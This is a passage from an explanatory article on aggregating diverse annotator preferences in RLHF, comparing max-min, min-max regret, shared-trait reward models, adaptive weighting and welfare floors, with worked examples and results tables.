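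### A weighted sum with an adversary

The max-min rule is also a weighted sum, but an imaginary adversary picks the weights after seeing the model and tries to make the sum as low as possible. The adversary's best move is to put all the weight on the type with the lowest reward, so

lowest possible value of (w_1 r_1 + … + w_K r_K) = lowest of r_1, …, r_K

For example, C gets all the weight for answer x, and the sum is 1. The types' shares don't appear on either side of the equation.

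Ramesh and colleagues use the same identity to turn training into a game between a model and a set of group weights. Each step draws a comparison from the data, raises the weight of its group according to the model's loss, and then updates the model in proportion to that weight. Large groups are drawn more often, so the algorithm cancels the difference in size by dividing by the group's share of the data in both updates. With shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, it multiplies the loss on a comparison by 1.4 if it came from A and by 10 if it came from C.

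A model that varies its answers can do better for the worst-served type than one that always gives the same answer. Suppose the weights start out equal, so that z has the highest weighted average reward and A is the worst-served type. The adversary then moves weight to A. Once A has more than 46%, with the rest divided evenly between B and C, x has a higher weighted average than z and C becomes the worst-served type. At equilibrium, the model gives x in 26% of replies, y in 29% and z in 45%, so every type gets an average of 5.4 points. The adversary's weights are then 45% for A, 29% for B and 26% for C. These weights depend only on the rewards, so they would be the same whether C made up 1% of the pool or 90%.

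### The MaxMin-RLHF training loop

Chakraborty and colleagues take the rule from the egalitarian principle in social choice theory. After fitting a reward function for each type by expectation-maximization, their algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Calculate the average reward that each type gets from the current model.
2. Find the type with the lowest average.
3. Update the model to raise that type's reward, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

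If another type falls behind, the next update serves that type instead.

The first test of the algorithm used the film-review task, where ordinary training had produced positive but long reviews. MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. Because the two groups' wishes were compatible, the test shows that the algorithm can find a good compromise where one exists, but not how it handles a real conflict.

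The larger experiment compared MaxMin-RLHF with pooled training on Tulu2-7B, using the three pairs of simulated groups mentioned earlier. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. Both methods used equal numbers of annotators from the two groups.

| Pair | First group, pooled training | First group, MaxMin-RLHF | Second group, pooled training | Second group, MaxMin-RLHF |
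|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.0% | 57.5% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 53.7% | 54.5% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| 3 | 55.9% | 57.8% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

With equal groups, MaxMin-RLHF raises the second group's win rate by 2 to 8 points over pooled models. The evaluation had only 50 prompts, which gives each win rate a margin of error of about 14 points, though it is encouraging that all six rose. The second group's lead is 10 to 15 points over pooled models trained with ten times as many annotators from the first group, but much of that could come from more balanced data, because Chakraborty and colleagues appear to have trained MaxMin-RLHF only on evenly split groups. The results are from 2024 and used small models, and an even split can't show whether the method protects a small type.

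### Comparing each type with its own best

Chidambaram and colleagues minimize the largest regret of any annotator type instead of maximizing the lowest reward. A type's regret is the reward it would get from a model trained for it alone, minus the reward it gets from the shared model.

| Answer | Regret of A | Regret of B | Regret of C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
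| y | 5 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| z | 7 | 4 | 0 | **7** |

Answer z wins again. If the model can vary its answers, the best mixture is x in a third of replies, y in a sixth and z in half, which gives each type 4.3 points less than its favourite answer would. Type B then gets 4.7 points and the others 5.7, because B's favourite is worth only 9 points.

Comparing types by regret avoids a problem with comparing them by reward. The peer-reviewed version of *SharedRep-RLHF* notes that Bradley–Terry judgements determine each group's rewards only up to an added constant. Adding three points to all of C's rewards, for example, would raise the lowest reward for y from 2 to 5, and the max-min rule would choose y instead of z. C's regret would stay the same, because its best possible reward would also rise by three points. The constant also doesn't affect how a weighted sum with fixed weights ranks the answers,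 because it raises every answer's score equally.

*SharedRep-RLHF* makes reward levels comparable by assuming that rewards are linear in a known set of features. This removes the free constant, but it doesn't show that a reward of 3 means the same satisfaction for two types. Regret still needs a common scale for reward differences, as equal weighting does.

### Size returns through the data

A type's size still affects the max-min rule's choices, because a small type supplies fewer judgements from which to learn its reward function. In the example, z beats y because z's lowest reward is 3 points, from A, and y's is 2, from C. If the developer overestimated C's reward for y by slightly more than a point, y would win. C supplies a tenth of the pool's annotators, so this error is more likely for C than for A.

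In the film-review tests in *SharedRep-RLHF*, MaxMin-RLHF served the minority about as well as the majority only once the minority reached about 20%. The paper explains this with a bound on the error in a type's reward function. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of judgements from that type. In a pool of 10,000 judgements, a 1% minority supplies 100 and a 20% minority supplies 2,000, so the bound is about 4.5 times as large for the 1% minority.

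The bound depends on the number of judgements, not the share. A 1% minority in a pool of a million supplies 10,000 judgements, five times as many as the 20% minority above. The 20% figure therefore describes one experiment and shouldn't serve as a general minimum.

*SharedRep-RLHF* addresses the problem by learning what the types have in common from everybody's judgements. A shared layer of the reward model extracts a few traits, such as brevity or correctness, and each type's reward function is a weighted mix of them. With two traits, a type's own judgements have to determine only one number, the balance between the two.

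The paper derives an error bound for this method that shrinks with the size of the whole dataset, regardless of the type's size. That seems too strong, because if a type supplied no judgements, nothing would determine its mix of traits, however much data the others supplied. Sharing traits reduces how much a developer must learn from a small type, but the developer still needs some of that type's judgements to learn its mix.

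The experiments compared the two methods on film reviews and school mathematics problems. In the film test, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority's score was 70% positive tone and 30% brevity. In the mathematics test, correctness made up 20% of both groups' scores. For the majority, the other 80% was brevity; for the minority, it was a Socratic style that leads the reader through guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score. The last row is for a model trained with the max-min rule on the groups' true rewards.

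| Minority's share | Films, MaxMin-RLHF | Films, shared traits | Mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True rewards | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

Sharing traits raised the minority's score at every size in the film test, by 16% for the smallest minority. In mathematics it more than doubled the score for a 5% minority but lowered it at 15% and 20%, perhaps because forcing the types to share traits introduces some error, which is worth accepting only when data are scarce. MaxMin-RLHF also did better in mathematics with a 1% minority than with 5% or 10%. A shortage of data can't explain that, so chance differences between training runs may be large. Neither method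 came close to the score with true rewards.

### Weights that adapt during training

MaxMin-RLHF updates the model for one type at a time and ignores the others' rewards at that step. Srewa and colleagues designed APPA, their method for federated training, to keep every group in the calculation while moving weight towards those that the model serves badly. Each group has a running score, made up of 80% of its previous score and 20% of its latest average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its weight is

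weight proportional to exp((1 − score) / 0.1)

A group whose score is 0.1 lower than another's gets 2.7 times the weight. Groups with scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 get weights of 9%, 24% and 67%. The algorithm combines the groups' rewards using these weights, but uses a plain average when the rewards are nearly equal, roughly when their standard deviation is less than a tenth of their mean.

Srewa and colleagues tested APPA on three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. The groups were countries in one set of opinion surveys and American demographic groups in another. APPA raised the worst-served group's score by up to 28% compared with equal averaging, mostly without lowering the average. When the models predicted how answers would be distributed within each country, APPA had both the highest average and the highest worst-group score for all three models. With Google's Gemma-2-2B, these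 scores were 0.861 and 0.843.

There were exceptions on the American surveys. With the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the max-min rule averaged 0.823 and APPA 0.780. When Llama-3.2-3B ranked the answers, APPA had the higher average, 0.499 against 0.434, but its worst-served group scored 0.285, compared with 0.294 under the max-min rule.

APPA usually beat the max-min rule on the worst group's score, even though the max-min rule is designed to maximize that score. This is probably because max-min training often failed to find the best model for its own objective. Srewa and colleagues suggest that learning can stall when each step uses only one group's reward. The results are therefore better evidence about how to train a model than about which objective is fairer. The worst-served country also scored within two points in a hundred of the average, so there was little conflict for the weighting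 to resolve.

### Welfare floors

A developer can also guarantee everyone a minimum and otherwise let numbers decide. Wojtowicz and colleagues call this harm-bounded alignment. If U_n is the welfare of person n, w_n that person's ordinary weight and b_n a minimum, the developer solves

maximize w_1 U_1 + … + w_N U_N, subject to U_n ≥ b_n for every n

Suppose the developer in the example weights types by pool share and sets a floor of 2 points for every type. Answer x gives C only 1 point, so the floor rules it out. Answers y and z both meet the floor, and y wins by 5.5 to 4.1.

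If the model can vary its answers, the floor lowers the average score much less. Answering x in 89% of replies and z in the other 11% also gives C 2 points, and the average annotator gets 7.1 points instead of 5.5. The table shows the best mixture for higher floors.

| Floor | Replies with x, y and z | A | B | C | Average annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 0%, 0% | 10 | 2 | 1 | 7.5 |
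| 2 | 89%, 0%, 11% | 9.2 | 2.3 | 2 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 53%, 15%, 32% | 7.0 | 4 | 4 | 6.1 |
| 5.4 | 26%, 29%, 45% | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

No model can meet a floor above 5.4, and the mixture in the last row is the max-min solution. The max-min rule is therefore the special case in which the developer raises the floor as far as possible. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that each further rise in the floors reduces total welfare by at least as much as the one before. Here, the average annotator loses 0.38 points when the floor rises from 1 to 2, 0.46 when it rises from 2 to 3, and 0.54 when it rises from 3 to 4.

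They also prove that the solution maximizes an ordinary weighted sum in which person n has the weight w_n + η_n. The extra weight η_n is never negative and is zero for anyone whose welfare is above the floor. With a floor of 2, C's weight rises from 0.10 to 0.48 before rescaling, while A and B keep 0.70 and 0.20. The proof requires a model that can mix its behaviour. If the model must give the same answer every time, no extra weight for C would select y, because as that weight grows, z's weighted sum overtakes y's long before y's overtakes x's.

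Because Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare against a coin toss, a floor of zero means that nobody may do worse than they would with random choices. The developer doesn't need to compare how strongly people feel to set this floor, because doubling all of someone's utilities doubles their gains and losses but doesn't turn a loss into a gain. The developer could instead let each person lose at most a fixed fraction of the most they could have gained.

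Researchers tried three floors on 2,387 annotators from the Community Alignment dataset. Without a floor, some annotators did worse than with a coin toss, whether they maximized total welfare, imitated pooled training or used a random dictatorship. The floors removed these losses, but average welfare fell further as the floor approached zero. Most of that fall came from protecting a few annotators who would otherwise have been below the floor. Leaving out one of them would have made almost everyone else better off.

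### When a tiny type decides

Such small groups can have even more influence under the max-min rule. Suppose 10 of 1,000 annotators form a fourth type, D, which gives x 3 points and the other answers none. The lowest reward is now 1 for x and 0 for y and z, so x wins. Equal weighting would still choose z, by 4.5 points to 4.0. Min-max regret would also choose z, because D's regret of 3 is smaller than A's regret of 7.

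Regret offers less protection if D's members have, or pretend to have, stronger preferences. Ten people who always choose x appear to have a very strong preference for it, and a fitted gap of ten points would be enough to make x win. The max-min rule treats these people the same whether they are conspirators, careless annotators who always click on the longer answer, or the only people in the pool with a particular disability.

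A minimum type size would help against the first two. The developer could, for example, protect only types with at least 5% of the annotators and merge smaller clusters into the nearest larger type. D would then lose its influence unless it recruited about forty more people. But a real minority of 4% would also lose its protection, and one of 6% could still determine the outcome. If the aim is to avoid unreliable estimates, a minimum number of judgements makes more sense than a minimum share. The developer can also fit the types separately on two random halves of the pool and check whether the same small type appears in both. This would expose many spurious types, but not a well-organized conspiracy.

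Floors limit a small type's influence in some cases. With a floor of 2 and a model that varies its answers, D changes nothing, because D already gets 2.7 points when the model gives x in 89% of replies. But if D liked only z, the model would have to give z in two thirds of replies, and the average annotator's reward would fall from 7.1 to 5.2.

Floors for individuals can be even more demanding. If one annotator's preferences are the exact opposite of the population's average, whatever raises average welfare lowers that person's, so a floor of zero would hold the average at the level of a coin toss. The developer can lower the floor, or apply it to the average welfare of a group, so that one unusual member matters less. Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a limit on how much total welfare everyone else may lose, compared with a reference model, for the sake of one person. When this limit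 applies, it lowers that person's weight instead of raising it. A developer can use both a floor and this limit, but they may conflict if the reference model leaves somebody below the floor.

### Large losses for small gains

The max-min rule can leave other users much worse off even when the worst-served type is large and genuine. Suppose one answer gives 99% of users 9 points and the remaining 1% 3 points, while another gives everyone 3.1. The max-min rule selects the second answer, so each member of the majority loses 5.9 points and each member of the minority gains 0.1. It would select the same answer if the minority made up 40% of users, though the loss would then fall on fewer people. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that worst-group training may be too cautious and lower average performance, and they also explore a compromise with ordinary training.

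Minimizing the largest regret avoids this result if no answer would give the minority more than 3.1 points, because the minority's regret under the first answer is then only 0.1. But if a third answer would give the minority 9 points and the majority none, the minority's regret under the first answer rises to 6, and the second answer wins with a largest regret of 5.9. The majority again loses 5.9 points per person so that the minority can gain 0.1. With a floor, the result depends heavily on the level the developer chooses, since a floor of 3 would allow the first answer and a floor of 3.1 would rule it out.

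A softer minimum avoids this sudden switch. Srewa and colleagues build on a formula from Park and colleagues, which combines individual rewards as

(1/α) × log(average of exp(α × reward))

When α is close to zero, this is the ordinary average, and as α becomes more negative, it approaches the lowest reward. If the developer applies it to individual users instead of types, group size affects the result again. At α = −1, the first answer scores 7.4 and the second 3.1. The second scores higher only if α is below about −46.

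Wojtowicz and colleagues offer another way to limit the price, which they call public spirit. A person may lose welfare compared with a reference model, but only if

(1 − γ) × the person's loss ≤ γ × the gain in average welfare

where γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, nobody may lose anything. At γ = ½, nobody may lose more than the average gains. In the original example with pool shares, replacing z with x raises the average by 3.4 points but costs each member of C nine, so the developer could make the change only if γ were at least 0.73.
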